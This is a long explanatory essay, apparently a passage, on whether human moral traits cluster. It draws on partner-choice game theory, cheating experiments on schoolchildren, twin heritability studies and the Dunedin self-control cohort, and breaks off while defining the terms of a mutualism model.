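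In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) contrast partner choice with partner control, in which two individuals cannot change partners and can only respond to cheating by cheating back. Their example of partner choice is the cleaner fish, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. The cleaner sometimes cheats by eating the larger fish's mucus, and the larger fish then leaves for another cleaner. Cleaners also behave better when another potential client is nearby. So partner choice among fish seems to produce good behaviour in front of an audience rather than good character.

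### Why sincerity might pay

The economist Robert Frank argued in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* that emotions commit people to acts that calculation would rule out. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that guilt keeps people from cheating when cheating would benefit them, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off.

Suppose Carla can lend Dev £100, which his business will turn into £300. If Dev cares only about money, he will keep all of it, so Carla does not lend and he gets nothing. If she can see that he would feel too guilty to do that, she lends, he gives back £150, and both end up better off. Guilt costs Dev £150 when he repays, but without it he would not have got the loan. This can work even if they deal only once and Carla has no other possible borrower.

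The weak point in Frank's account is that keeping the money is still Dev's most profitable move once he has it. A borrower who seemed prone to guilt before the loan but felt none after keeping the money would do best. *Emotions as strategic signals* objects that Frank relies on "constrained maximization", the philosopher David Gauthier's view that it is rational for people to cooperate with like-minded others even when cheating would gain them more. It argues that this view has not survived criticism.

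Nesse (2016), in *Social selection is a powerful explanation for prosociality*, explains generosity by competition for partners. A preference for generous partners could have made people extravagantly generous, much as peahens' preferences helped give peacocks extravagant tails. The process might reinforce itself, because generous people and people who prefer generous partners end up together, and both do well. Geoffroy, Baumard and André, in *Why cooperation is not running away*, dispute that this process leads to such extreme generosity.

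Baumard and colleagues expect partner choice to favour fairness rather than extreme generosity. Suppose one hunter puts three days into a joint hunt and another puts in one. If the first hunter gets less than three times as much meat as the second, he would do better to put one day into each of three other hunts. People lose partners if they offer too little and get exploited if they offer too much, so fair dealing can begin as selfish calculation. But people then compete to look reliable, and someone who values fairness for its own sake is a safer partner than someone who is fair only when it benefits them. On this account, the competition eventually favoured a genuine moral sense.

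These accounts predict different sets of linked traits. Frank's account covers revenge as well as guilt, so it gives no special reason for good traits to go together. Baumard and colleagues predict a cluster of traits that make someone a good partner, which would include honesty and fairness but not purity or piety. They also leave out self-sacrifice for the greater good, because someone willing to sacrifice himself for a larger group might sacrifice his partners too.

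Partner choice could link behaviour across situations if people have the same partners in everything they do. Baumard and colleagues quote an anthropologist's account of the Chenchu, hunter-gatherers in India. A Chenchu man who behaves badly can move to another group, but there are usually only two or three he could join. Unlike a city-dweller, he can't deal casually with people who don't care how he acts elsewhere, so if he is mean in one part of life, he may lose partners in all the others.

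### The envelope game

People are impressed by a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, and warier of one who first asks how many pages it has. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain this with a game between two players. Each round has four steps:

1. Player 1 receives a sealed envelope that states how much she would gain by cheating this time. The temptation is low with probability p and high otherwise.
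2. She decides whether to look inside.
3. She cooperates or cheats.
4. Player 2, who has seen both decisions, stays or leaves. If he stays, there is another round with probability w.

When player 1 cooperates, she gets a and player 2 gets b. When she cheats, she gets c_low or c_high, both larger than a, and player 2 gets d, which is a loss. Low temptations, which occur with probability p, are more common than high ones. Hoffman and colleagues assume that pb + (1 − p)d is negative, so player 2 would rather have no relationship than one with someone who cheats whenever the temptation is high.

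A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose player 2 leaves as soon as player 1 looks. Cooperating without looking is then an equilibrium if

a / (1 − w) ≥ p × c_low + (1 − p) × c_high

The left side is player 1's expected payoff from a lasting relationship, which runs for 1 / (1 − w) rounds on average, and the right side is the average temptation. Only the average matters because looking ends the relationship anyway, so if player 1 looks, they might as well cheat whatever the envelope contains.

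Suppose instead that player 2 doesn't mind looking and leaves only if player 1 cheats. Looking and then always cooperating is an equilibrium only if

a / (1 − w) ≥ c_high

Now the relationship has to be worth more to player 1 than the largest temptation, because she can look every time and wait to cheat until she would gain the most from it.

To put invented numbers into these conditions, let w be 0.8, so that a relationship lasts five rounds on average, and let cooperation give each player 1 per round. The temptation is 2 nine times out of ten and 20 the tenth time, which averages 3.8. Cheating costs player 2 12. The relationship is worth 5 to player 1, which is more than the average temptation but much less than the largest. Her expected totals are:

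| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 leaves if she looks or cheats | Player 2 leaves only if she cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 5 | 5 |
| Look, but always cooperate | 1 | 5 |
| Look, and cheat only when the temptation is high | 2.9 | 10.4 |
| Always cheat | 3.8 | 3.8 |

If player 2 tolerates looking, player 1 does best by cheating selectively, and player 2 loses 1.1 on average. If player 2 leaves the first time player 1 looks, player 1 does best by not looking, and both players get 5. With these payoffs, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium when relationships last at least 3.8 rounds on average, and looking becomes harmless only at 20 rounds. Between 3.8 and 20 rounds, player 2 can trust only a partner who does not look.

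Mutual distrust, in which player 1 always cheats and player 2 always leaves, is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, starting from many random mixtures. Some populations ended in distrust and others in cooperating without looking. The same equations describe evolution, learning from rewards and imitation of successful people, so the result does not depend on genes. The players do not have to reason about the game either, because a feeling that it is wrong to weigh up the sacrifice has the same effect. Hoffman and colleagues think that love works this way, which could be why suggesting a prenuptial agreement can damage a relationship.

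The game includes only one kind of cooperation, but the same reasoning applies to character. Hoffman and colleagues describe a politician who starts to support gay marriage once it becomes popular. Women's rights activists should distrust him too, even if he has always supported women's rights, because he has shown that he drops causes when they stop benefiting him. Observers can use one act to predict unrelated ones because the same motive lies behind them.

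### Whom people trust in experiments

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the theory in two experiments with economic games. In one, participants chose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them, and in the other, the researchers timed how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when observers could see how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating cooperators were indeed more trustworthy.

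Attempts to replicate this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the study, which failed. That replication was part of *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister and colleagues, 2024), which repeated 26 online social science experiments. Of these, 54 per cent replicated, and the new effects averaged 45 per cent of the original size.

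In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) found more support for part of the theory. They planned for 653 decision-makers in each condition. Each could check the personal cost before deciding whether to help someone, and an observer then chose how much money to entrust to them. Helpers who did not check were again more trustworthy, but the evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed. This is a problem for the theory, because not checking benefits helpers only if other people reward it.

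Other experiments test whether people trust those who refuse to harm one person for the greater good, and Everett, Pizarro and Crockett reported in 2016 that they do. A follow-up, *The costs of being consequentialist*, measured this trust by having participants read a moral dilemma and then play a trust game, a standard version of Carla's loan to Dev. Participants could send up to $0.30 to another player, the experimenters doubled whatever they sent, and the other player decided how much to return. People who send more presumably expect to get more back.

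In many such studies, observers prefer people who refuse to do harm. But Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) point out in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* that these studies used only a narrow set of dilemmas and that the preference is not universal.

Trust in people who refuse to do harm may also be misplaced. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* used a trust game with real money and a dilemma about whether to drop one person through a trapdoor to save others. According to the corrected figures in Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2019), *Correction*, participants sent 69.2 per cent of their money to players who refused to do this and 57.7 per cent to players who accepted it. But the refusers were no more trustworthy than the other players. An earlier study with hypothetical games also found no difference in trustworthiness, though its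 refusers were more cooperative in a group game.

### Could a selective cheat do better?

Partner choice directly rewards a good reputation, and rewards good character only to the extent that it leads to one. Someone who cheats only when nobody will find out keeps both their reputation and what they gained by cheating. Baumard and colleagues acknowledge that intelligent sociopaths tend to behave this way, but they argue that it is risky, because a cheat who wrongly assumes there are no witnesses even once can lose the trust of a whole community through gossip. Constantly working out when it is safe to cheat also takes effort, so being sincere may be the safest and easiest way to appear sincere.

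In the envelope game, player 2 always sees whether player 1 looks. Suppose instead that player 2 notices only some looks, and leaves when he notices one or when player 1 cheats. With the invented payoffs above, unless player 2 notices at least 42 per cent of looks, player 1 earns more by looking and cheating only when the temptation is high than by not looking. If the high temptation were larger, player 2 would have to notice more looks to deter faking.

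People can judge each other's character to some extent. Baumard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 122 secondary school students from six classes anonymously divided money between themselves and others, then guessed what their classmates had done. They guessed better than chance, and were more accurate about friends and about classmates they disliked. More generous students also tended to be friends with one another, whereas spouses are only slightly alike in personality. This supports the idea that people reveal their character without meaning to, but guesses can be better than chance and still often be wrong, and the game gave the students no particular reason to hide what they were like.

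In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) gave people a reason to hide their lack of generosity. Participants first chose between a generous and a mean split of some money, and some of them knew that a trust game would follow. Before that game, some could only reveal or conceal their true choice, while others could lie about it. Mean participants lied when they could, and then betrayed the people who trusted them. Generosity was most persuasive when others could be sure it was real and the generous person had not known about the trust game when choosing. So faking generosity is common when people can easily lie about it, but people also discount generosity that might be fake.

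Acts that require a sacrifice are harder to fake than words. *Cooperating to show that you care* models a person who can make a sacrifice to help someone before asking for their trust. This help is an honest signal only if it is worthwhile for people who will repay trust and not for people who will betray it. Suppose that trust is worth 10 to a faithful partner over a long relationship and 5 to a traitor who uses it once. A sacrifice of 3 is worthwhile for both, so it doesn't distinguish them, while a sacrifice of 7 is worthwhile only for the faithful partner. If a single betrayal were worth 20, any sacrifice worthwhile for the faithful partner would also be worthwhile for the traitor, so this kind of help is least informative when betrayal is most tempting.

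Partner choice can also reward acts that help nobody. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models people who make costly contributions to show that they will repay trust later. In the model, whether people contribute does not depend on how much others benefit, so a pointless display of loyalty can work as well as real help. A gang could select reliable members this way without making them kind to outsiders.

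Partner choice could explain why most people have a moral sense without explaining why some have more of it than others. In several of the simulated outcomes, everyone in player 1's position ends up with the same strategy, which leaves no differences to correlate. A few cheats might persist if observers grow careless when nearly everyone is honest. Honesty and kindness would then correlate if people differed in their general concern for others, but not if they differed in each trait separately.

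### What partner choice requires

Partner choice favours consistent goodness most clearly when people deal with each other repeatedly and a lasting relationship is worth more than the average temptation. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) shows that cooperating without checking the temptation to defect can also be advantageous in a non-repeated game, if it makes someone a more attractive partner. In either case, observers must be able to see something of how a person decides and generalise from one act to the person's character. If they judged each kind of behaviour separately, a reputation for honest trading would not help anyone find partners for other activities. Observers also need the option to leave, because someone without alternatives may have to tolerate a cheat.

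## One disposition to be good, or several evolved moral faculties

People who judge someone's character from one honest act assume that honesty predicts good behaviour in other situations. Psychologists have argued about this assumption since the 1920s. Some think people have several moral faculties that evolved separately, so a loyal man may well be unfair. Others think one disposition underlies most good and bad conduct, so a man who cheats at cards is also more likely to bully his employees.

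### Separate faculties

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgement to at least five evolved concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The theory classes care and fairness as "individualising" concerns, which protect individual people, and loyalty, authority and purity as "binding" concerns, which hold groups together.

Oliver Scott Curry's rival theory, morality-as-cooperation, starts from game theory. Curry identifies seven problems people had to solve to live together and matches each with a type of morality.

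| Problem | Type of morality |
|---|---|
| Sharing resources with relatives | Family values |
| Coordinating for mutual advantage | Group loyalty |
| Exchanging favours over time | Reciprocity |
| Winning a contest by showing strength | Heroism |
| Ending a contest by giving way | Deference |
| Dividing a disputed resource | Fairness |
| Respecting prior possession | Property rights |

Purity is missing from this list. Behavioral Scientist's *What’s Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory* argues that purity should not count as a foundation, because avoiding germs is no more a problem of cooperation than avoiding predators is.

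The two theories list different faculties but predict the same kind of pattern. Answers to two questions about loyalty should correlate strongly, while answers about loyalty and fairness should correlate weakly or not at all. Each faculty should also have some genetic influences of its own. But the questionnaires mostly measure what people consider morally relevant, which can differ from how they behave.

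### A single disposition

Honesty-humility, the sixth trait of the HEXACO scheme, covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. Someone low on it is willing to exploit others in many ways, so lying, cheating and showing off should be correlated.

In 2018, Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler proposed a broader disposition called the dark factor of personality, or D. They define it as a general tendency to put one's own benefit first while ignoring, accepting or even enjoying the harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so. On their account, nine "dark" traits, including narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and spitefulness, are expressions of D. A sadist and a swindler harm people in different ways, but both give other people's interests too little weight.

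If this is right, all the dark traits should correlate positively. Once researchers know someone's D score, the narrower traits should also add almost nothing to predictions of how selfishly that person behaves. When researchers tested this with 58 traits and decisions about how to divide real money, none of the traits meaningfully improved the prediction.

D is less clearly a new discovery. Honesty-humility shares up to 90 per cent of its variance with the dark triad of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people cynically), so some critics think D is mostly low honesty-humility. Researchers also disagree about what the dark traits have in common. PsyPost's *New study provides insight into the psychological core of dark personality traits* lists several proposed cores, including honesty-humility, aggressiveness, selfishness and primary psychopathy.

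D is also only partly the opposite of being nice. In a sample of 1,156 people, it shared 35 per cent of its variance with a broad blend of agreeableness, honesty-humility and altruism. Some people are not especially warm but would not exploit anyone.

### Eleven thousand children and the chance to cheat

The classic evidence is behavioural. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May directed the Character Education Inquiry, a five-year project at Teachers College, Columbia University. They gave about 11,000 schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal with no apparent risk of detection. The tests took place in classrooms, at home, at parties and in athletic contests. Hartshorne and May published the results in three volumes, beginning with *Studies in Deceit* (1928).

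In one test, the researchers secretly copied the children's exam papers, then handed them back with an answer key so the children could mark their own. They then compared each paper with its copy to find any altered answers. In another test, children had to shut their eyes and make pencil marks inside small circles, which is nearly impossible to do well without peeking. To measure stealing, the researchers left coins in boxes of puzzles and checked which boxes came back without them. To measure lying, they asked children whether they had cheated on earlier tests. They measured moral knowledge separately, using written tests that Hartshorne and May (1927) describe in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*.

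Most of the children Hartshorne and May tested were neither consistently honest nor consistently dishonest. The correlation between two different tests of deceit averaged only a little over 0.2. Behaviour was much more consistent when the situation stayed the same. Copying from an answer key in March correlated at nearly 0.8 with copying from a key on a similar test in October. They concluded that honesty is a set of specific habits tied to situations rather than a general trait.

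### Why adding tests together changes the picture

A single test is a poor measure of a general tendency, because a child's behaviour on one afternoon also depends on the subject, the teacher and luck. These influences partly cancel out when scores from many tests are averaged. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much reliability increases as tests are added.

Suppose that every test has a variance of 1 and that any two tests correlate at r. The total of k tests then has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r. Its covariance with the total of k other tests of the same kind is k²r, because each of the k tests in one set is paired with each of the k tests in the other. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the two totals, which is the reliability of either:

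reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With ten tests and an average correlation of 0.2, this is

10 × 0.2 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 2 / 2.8 = 0.71

| Number of tests | Reliability of the total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.83 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a child in the more honest half on one test has a 56 per cent chance of being in the more honest half on another. The chance rises to 75 per cent when the comparison is between two totals of ten tests each.

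Hartshorne and May's own tests of helpfulness show the effect. Single tests again correlated with each other at only about 0.2. But the total of five tests correlated at 0.61 with the children's reputation for helpfulness among teachers and classmates, who saw them every day and had noticed a pattern that no single test could measure well.

Adding tests together helps much less in predicting a single act. The total of ten tests would correlate only 0.38 with one new test, and even perfect knowledge of the general tendency would raise this only to √0.2 ≈ 0.45. So Hartshorne and May were right that one honest act is weak evidence about the next, but this doesn't rule out a general trait of honesty.

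### Is there a general factor in the children's behaviour?

Julius Maller, who had worked on the inquiry, looked for a general factor with a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman had devised for intelligence tests. If one factor explains all the correlations between four tests, each correlation is the product of two loadings. The following difference must then be zero:

(r₁₂ × r₃₄) − (r₁₃ × r₂₄) = 0

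For example, if four tests load on a single common factor at 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, their correlations give 0.30 × 0.12 − 0.24 × 0.15 = 0. If the first two tests both involved copying from a key, and so correlated at 0.50 instead of 0.30, the difference would be 0.024. Maller found a common factor in measures of honesty, helpfulness, self-control and persistence. He took it to be a readiness to give up an immediate gain for a larger one later, which sounds more like self-control than concern for others.

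Roger Burton reanalysed the deceit tests in 1963 and found a general factor that accounted for roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the variation. This is consistent with the low correlations in the original study, since six tests that all correlated at 0.25 would give (1 + 5 × 0.25) / 6 = 0.375. Burton concluded that children have a general tendency to resist temptation, but he agreed with Hartshorne and May that nobody is simply honest or dishonest.

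Part of this factor may have little to do with character. Hartshorne and May found that more intelligent children cheated less, and a child who already knows the answers has less reason to copy them. The factor could also come from many overlapping habits rather than a single disposition, similar to Godfrey Thomson's argument about intelligence tests.

### Twins and moral values

Twin studies could help decide between the two views by showing whether moral concerns share genetic influences, but researchers disagree about whether the concerns are heritable at all. Kevin Smith and colleagues (2017) measured moral foundations in Australian twins twice, about two years apart, and found that they were neither clearly heritable nor stable. Smith said in a University of Nebraska–Lincoln article, *Study shakes foundation of morals’ role in political ideology*, that he would be very interested in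 a study that found the foundations highly heritable.

Haidt replied on the website for his book The Righteous Mind that the first questionnaire was too short and too poor to measure the foundations. He accepted that the second was better, but thought little could be concluded about heritability and nothing about stability.

*Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, a 2020 follow-up from Smith's side, reanalysed the questionnaires in ways meant to favour heritability, for instance by dropping questions on which fraternal twins were at least as similar as identical twins. The heritability estimates were still only 12 to 14 per cent for the short questionnaire and 23 to 24 per cent for the longer one, and models with no genetic influence fitted just as well. Answers to moral dilemmas, however, were heritable.

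Zakharin and Bates (2022) reached a very different result in two samples totalling 2,020 people. They estimated heritability at 49 per cent for the individualising domain and 66 per cent for the binding domain. They also needed a general factor of moral concern, which was 40 per cent heritable. Only some of the five foundations had clear genetic influences of their own. People may learn to distinguish loyalty from respect for authority, for example, or the short questionnaires may have missed the genetic differences.

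These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Smith's side estimated the heritability of questionnaire scores, which contain a lot of measurement error, while Zakharin and Bates estimated the heritability of underlying factors. A factor that is 49 per cent heritable but accounts for half of the variation in a short scale makes the scale only about 25 per cent heritable. But estimates for underlying factors depend on how well the model fits the data. In *Remapping the foundations of morality* (2021), Zakharin and Bates found that existing models of the questionnaire fitted poorly, and had to develop a new one.

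Twin data also give some support to Curry's seven types. Health & Medicine Week's *Modular Morals* (2024) summarises a preprint on a large twin sample. Several heritable mechanisms influenced moral values in that sample, and models with fewer than seven factors fitted poorly. A general factor was also needed, but its heritability was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that it may reflect response bias, as when some people rate every moral consideration as important. The general factor in Zakharin and Bates's data could have the same source, because genes may influence how people fill in questionnaires.

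Utilitarian thinking, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone, also seems to involve more than one trait. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* reports a heritability of 58 per cent for impartial concern for everyone's welfare and 42 per cent for willingness to harm some people for the greater good. The genetic influences on the two were largely independent.

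### Twins and the dark traits

Honesty-humility and the dark traits are more consistently heritable. *The Nature and Nurture of HEXACO Personality Trait Differences* studied 573 German twin pairs and their relatives and found that genes accounted for about half of the variation in the HEXACO traits. Spouses were somewhat alike in honesty-humility because of their circumstances, including similar social backgrounds, so mate choice is unlikely to have linked the genes for honesty with those for other virtues.

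*Behavioral genetic study of the dark triad of personality and moral development* cites earlier heritability estimates of 64 per cent for psychopathy and 59 per cent for narcissism. ScienceAlert's *Large twin study reveals a surprise about narcissism* reports a lower estimate for narcissism, 50 per cent, from a much larger study that found no effect of growing up in the same home.

High heritability does not show that traits belong together, since the six HEXACO traits are all substantially heritable but most barely correlate. Support for the D factor requires evidence that the dark traits share genetic influences, and some twin studies suggest that they do. *Beyond the Big Five* compared 358 identical and 98 fraternal pairs and found that the dark triad's correlations with other personality traits came mainly from shared genes and individual experience. Another study gave 1,090 pairs of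 16- and 17-year-old twins a questionnaire on manipulativeness, callousness and impulsiveness. Genes strongly influenced a general psychopathic factor behind all three, and also had separate effects on some of them. This factor is narrower than D, but the pattern fits a common tendency existing alongside more specific ones.

### How both views could be right

Suppose that a common tendency accounts for 20 per cent of the variation in every moral test, the faculty being tested for another 20 per cent, and the situation and chance for the remaining 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they produce a familiar pattern. Two tests of fairness would correlate at 0.4, and a test of fairness would correlate with a test of loyalty at 0.2. The total score on ten tests, each of a different faculty, would still have a reliability of 0.71, even though the common tendency accounts for only 20 per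 cent of the variation in each test.

In this model, whether improving one trait improves others depends on what is raised. Raising a person's common tendency by one standard deviation would raise every test score by √0.2 = 0.45 standard deviations. Raising only the faculty for fairness by one standard deviation would also raise fairness scores by 0.45 standard deviations, but it would leave loyalty unchanged.

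*Modular morals* (Wilkinson, Curry and colleagues, 2024) looked for general and specific moral mechanisms in the brain. Its meta-analysis of earlier imaging studies favoured a combination of the two, but its comparison of moral values with grey matter volume in 607 people found no reliable associations, so the brain evidence for a combination is thin. The behavioural evidence is better and seems to fit a weak common tendency with a lot of more specific variation.

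### What would count against each view

It would be hard to argue that moral faculties are completely separate if people's total scores for conduct in different domains correlated clearly, even after researchers had ruled out response bias and differences in intelligence or upbringing. Hartshorne and May's deceit tests cannot settle this, because cheating, lying and stealing are all forms of dishonesty. A milder claim is that separate faculties exist alongside a common tendency. That claim would fail if two tests of fairness correlated no more strongly with each other than with a test of loyalty, and if large twin studies with good measures found no genetic influences specific to fairness or to loyalty.

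The D factor would be in doubt if a trait such as sadism predicted selfish choices that D did not, or if totals for different kinds of exploitative conduct were uncorrelated. The claim that D causes dark traits would also fail if people came to give others' interests more weight but only some of their dark traits weakened. This is difficult to test in people, but researchers have tried something similar by fine-tuning language models on dark-trait questionnaires.

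The hypothesis that people have a mixture of common and specific tendencies is harder to refute, because almost any set of positive correlations fits some version of it. To test it, researchers would have to specify the size of each part in advance and then predict how people behave on new tests.

Evolved moral faculties require ancestors who faced the same social problems over many generations, and genes that shaped how their descendants responded to those problems. A disposition like D requires only that individuals make choices affecting others and differ consistently in how much weight they give others' interests.

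## The Dunedin cohort: from childhood self-control to broad adult outcomes

Traits can also become correlated because an early trait changes later ones. A boy who acts without thinking may fall behind at school, make friends with others who have fallen behind, and start smoking and stealing with them. By 30 he may have bad lungs, debts and a criminal record, even though no single gene or moral disposition produced all three. Psychologists call this a developmental cascade. Testing for one requires following the same people for decades, as researchers in Dunedin, New Zealand, have done since the early 1970s.

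### A thousand children from age 3 to 32

The Dunedin study covers 1,037 children born between April 1972 and March 1973. Researchers assessed their self-control at ages 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Parents, teachers, research staff and, later, the children themselves reported on behaviors such as acting before thinking, giving up easily and struggling to wait their turn. All children do these things sometimes, so Terrie Moffitt, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues combined the reports into one score. In *Children's Self-Control and the Health and Wealth of their Nation*, Moffitt (2012) explains that a low score meant a child had problems that lasted for years and that people in different settings noticed.

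At age 32, 96 per cent of the surviving participants took part again. The researchers gave them medical examinations and blood tests, interviewed them about money and drugs, searched official records and questioned people who knew them well. According to Duke University's fact sheet on the results, *A gradient of childhood-self control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (2011), participants with low self-control as children had more gum disease, sexually transmitted infections and drug dependence, fewer savings and more missed payments. They were also more likely to have a criminal conviction or to have a child growing up in a single-parent home.

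When the researchers divided the participants into fifths by childhood self-control, 43 per cent of the lowest fifth had a criminal record, compared with 13 per cent of the highest (Jarrett, 2011, *Childhood self-control linked with multiple outcomes at age 32*). Serious health problems affected 27 per cent of the lowest fifth and 11 per cent of the highest. Outcomes improved steadily from each fifth to the next, so a few very troubled children at the bottom can't have produced the whole pattern.

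Children with better self-control tend to be more intelligent and to come from better-off families. The researchers therefore adjusted for IQ and social class, which in effect compares children who are alike in both. Self-control still predicted the outcomes. Moffitt found the same gradient among girls, among children from high-income families and among children without attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Self-control at age 3 predicted the outcomes by itself, though far more weakly than the combined score did.

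Most of these outcomes are circumstances rather than traits, so they are indirect evidence about whether good traits cluster. The measure closest to kindness came from home visits, where researchers filmed participants with their first child when the child turned three. Experts who knew nothing else about the parents rated the films. Moffitt reports that parents with little self-control as children were less warm and less sensitive to their child's needs.

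### The follow-up at 45

In *Childhood self-control forecasts the pace of midlife aging*, Richmond-Rakerd, Caspi and colleagues followed the same people to age 45. They measured how fast participants' bodies were ageing, using measures such as brain scans, walking speed and how old their faces looked. They also measured how well prepared participants were for old age. The table shows how much each outcome differs, in standard deviations, for each additional standard deviation of childhood self-control.

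| Outcome at 45 | Unadjusted | Adjusted for childhood IQ and social class |
|---|---|---|
| Faster ageing | −0.35 | −0.20 |
| Preparation for health problems | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Financial preparation | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Social support and satisfaction | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The adjustment reduces the first three associations by about two fifths. This may be too much, because a well-off family or higher intelligence could be part of what helps a child develop self-control. Richmond-Rakerd and colleagues do not settle whether it is.

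Many participants' self-control changed relative to other people's. Childhood and adult self-control scores correlated only 0.33, compared with 0.77 for both IQ and height. Those whose self-control improved aged more slowly than those whose self-control declined, as expected if self-control affects ageing. But the study was observational, and a good job or marriage could have both improved self-control and slowed ageing.

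Among adults with equal self-control at midlife, those who had more of it as children were still ageing more slowly and were better off financially. This result fits a cascade particularly well, because early impulsiveness may have consequences, such as a smoking habit or a missed qualification, that outlast it. However, the researchers measured adult self-control with brief personality scales. If those scales missed real differences between adults, the childhood score would reflect them and seem to have a lasting effect of its own.

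### Marshmallows

In the best-known test of children's self-control, the psychologist Walter Mischel offered them a choice between a small treat now, such as one marshmallow, and a bigger treat if they waited. The children who waited had better school results and fewer disciplinary problems as teenagers. A 2018 re-examination found a weaker link. According to Richmond-Rakerd and colleagues, later studies found smaller associations in more representative samples and after adjusting for social class and cognitive ability.

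They suggest that many reports over several years might predict later life better than a single task does. This is plausible for the same reason ten of Hartshorne and May's honesty tests were better than one. But a teacher's rating can also reflect things other than self-control, such as cleverness or general bad behaviour, which would make it a better predictor without making it a better measure of self-control.

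### Self-control or conduct problems?

Fergusson, Boden and Horwood tested this possibility in *Childhood self-control and adult outcomes*. They had followed 1,265 children in Christchurch, another New Zealand city, from birth in 1977 to age 30. They built a self-control score from similar questions and first repeated the Dunedin analysis. Self-control predicted 13 of 14 outcomes, all except major depression.

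| Outcome by age 30 | Lowest fifth for self-control | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested or convicted | 46% | 8% |
| Ten or more violent offences | 19% | 2% |
| Dependent on nicotine | 50% | 18% |
| University degree | 7% | 54% |
| Major depression | 50% | 47% |

They then adjusted for conduct problems, meaning aggressive, defiant and antisocial behaviour between ages 6 and 10. This measure overlapped heavily with self-control. The two correlated at −0.76, and the self-control score included fighting and losing one's temper quickly. Before any adjustment, children with one standard deviation more self-control had about half the odds of arrest or conviction (an odds ratio of 0.49). The ratio was 0.61 after adjusting for sex, IQ and class, and 0.80 in the final model with conduct problems, which is not clearly different from no effect. In that model, only four outcomes remained clearly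 related to self-control: violent offending, dependence on welfare, income and getting a degree.

Fergusson and colleagues point out that this result has two possible explanations. Low self-control may lead to conduct problems, which lead to crime. In that case, adjusting for conduct problems hides part of self-control's effect. Or low self-control may be one symptom of a broader tendency to misbehave, and improving it might do little about the other symptoms. They favour programmes aimed at conduct problems, though many of these also teach self-control.

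### How one problem leads to others

The Dunedin researchers identified intermediate steps, which they called snares. Children with low self-control were more likely to start smoking in adolescence, leave school without qualifications or have an unplanned baby as teenagers. These events partly accounted for their poor outcomes at 32. But among people who avoided all three, those with low childhood self-control still did worse, so there must be other routes from low self-control to poor outcomes.

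Dodge, Greenberg and Malone (2008), in *Testing an idealized dynamic cascade model of the development of serious violence*, tested a longer sequence. Dodge and colleagues followed 754 American children from 27 schools every year from kindergarten to Grade 11, roughly ages 5 to 18, using reports from parents, teachers, classmates and others. They found that each step predicted the next:

1. Children from disadvantaged surroundings more often had harsh, inconsistent parents.
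2. Children with such parents more often lagged behind in social and thinking skills.
3. Those who lagged behind developed more conduct problems.
4. Children with conduct problems did worse in elementary school, both in lessons and with classmates.
5. The parents of children who were failing supervised them less.
6. Children with less supervision made more friends who broke rules.
7. Teenagers with such friends were more often seriously violent.

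A cascade of this kind is far from inevitable. Suppose each step correlated 0.5 with the next, which would be quite strong, and there were no other routes. Conduct problems would then correlate with violence, four steps later, at only 0.5⁴ = 0.06. The real association between childhood conduct problems and adult crime is much stronger, so a single chain can't fully explain it. *Transactional Pathways from Early Externalizing Behavior to Adolescent Delinquency* explains that cascade models also allow early problems to affect much later ones directly, and allow effects to run in both directions. For instance, a father exasperated by a difficult child may spend less time with the child, whose behaviour then gets worse.

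Each step is also an opportunity to intervene. In Medical Xpress's *'Cascading effect' of childhood experiences may explain serious teen violence* (2008), Dodge says that contact with friends, school and parents can change a child's path at every stage, and that training for parents and children is available. But the study did not change any of the steps, so one step may predict another without causing it. For example, parents may supervise a teenager less because the teenager has already started going out with the wrong friends.

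### When growing abilities help each other

Cascades mostly start with one problem and spread outwards, but traits can also help each other grow. They can then all end up correlated with each other, as if they had a common cause. In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed this process, which they call mutualism, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. They used it to explain why people who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others. For example, better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, which in turn make short-term memory more efficient.

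They compare a person to a lake. Lakes with clean water may also have more plants and more kinds of fish. The parts of a lake affect one another, so biologists need not suppose that each lake has a general quality that causes all of these.

The model borrows an equation from the study of animal populations:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ × Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum Σ runs over all the other abilities j. The terms are:

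- xᵢ is a child's current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ sets the speed of growth.
- Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help from the others. It differs between people, mainly for biological reasons.
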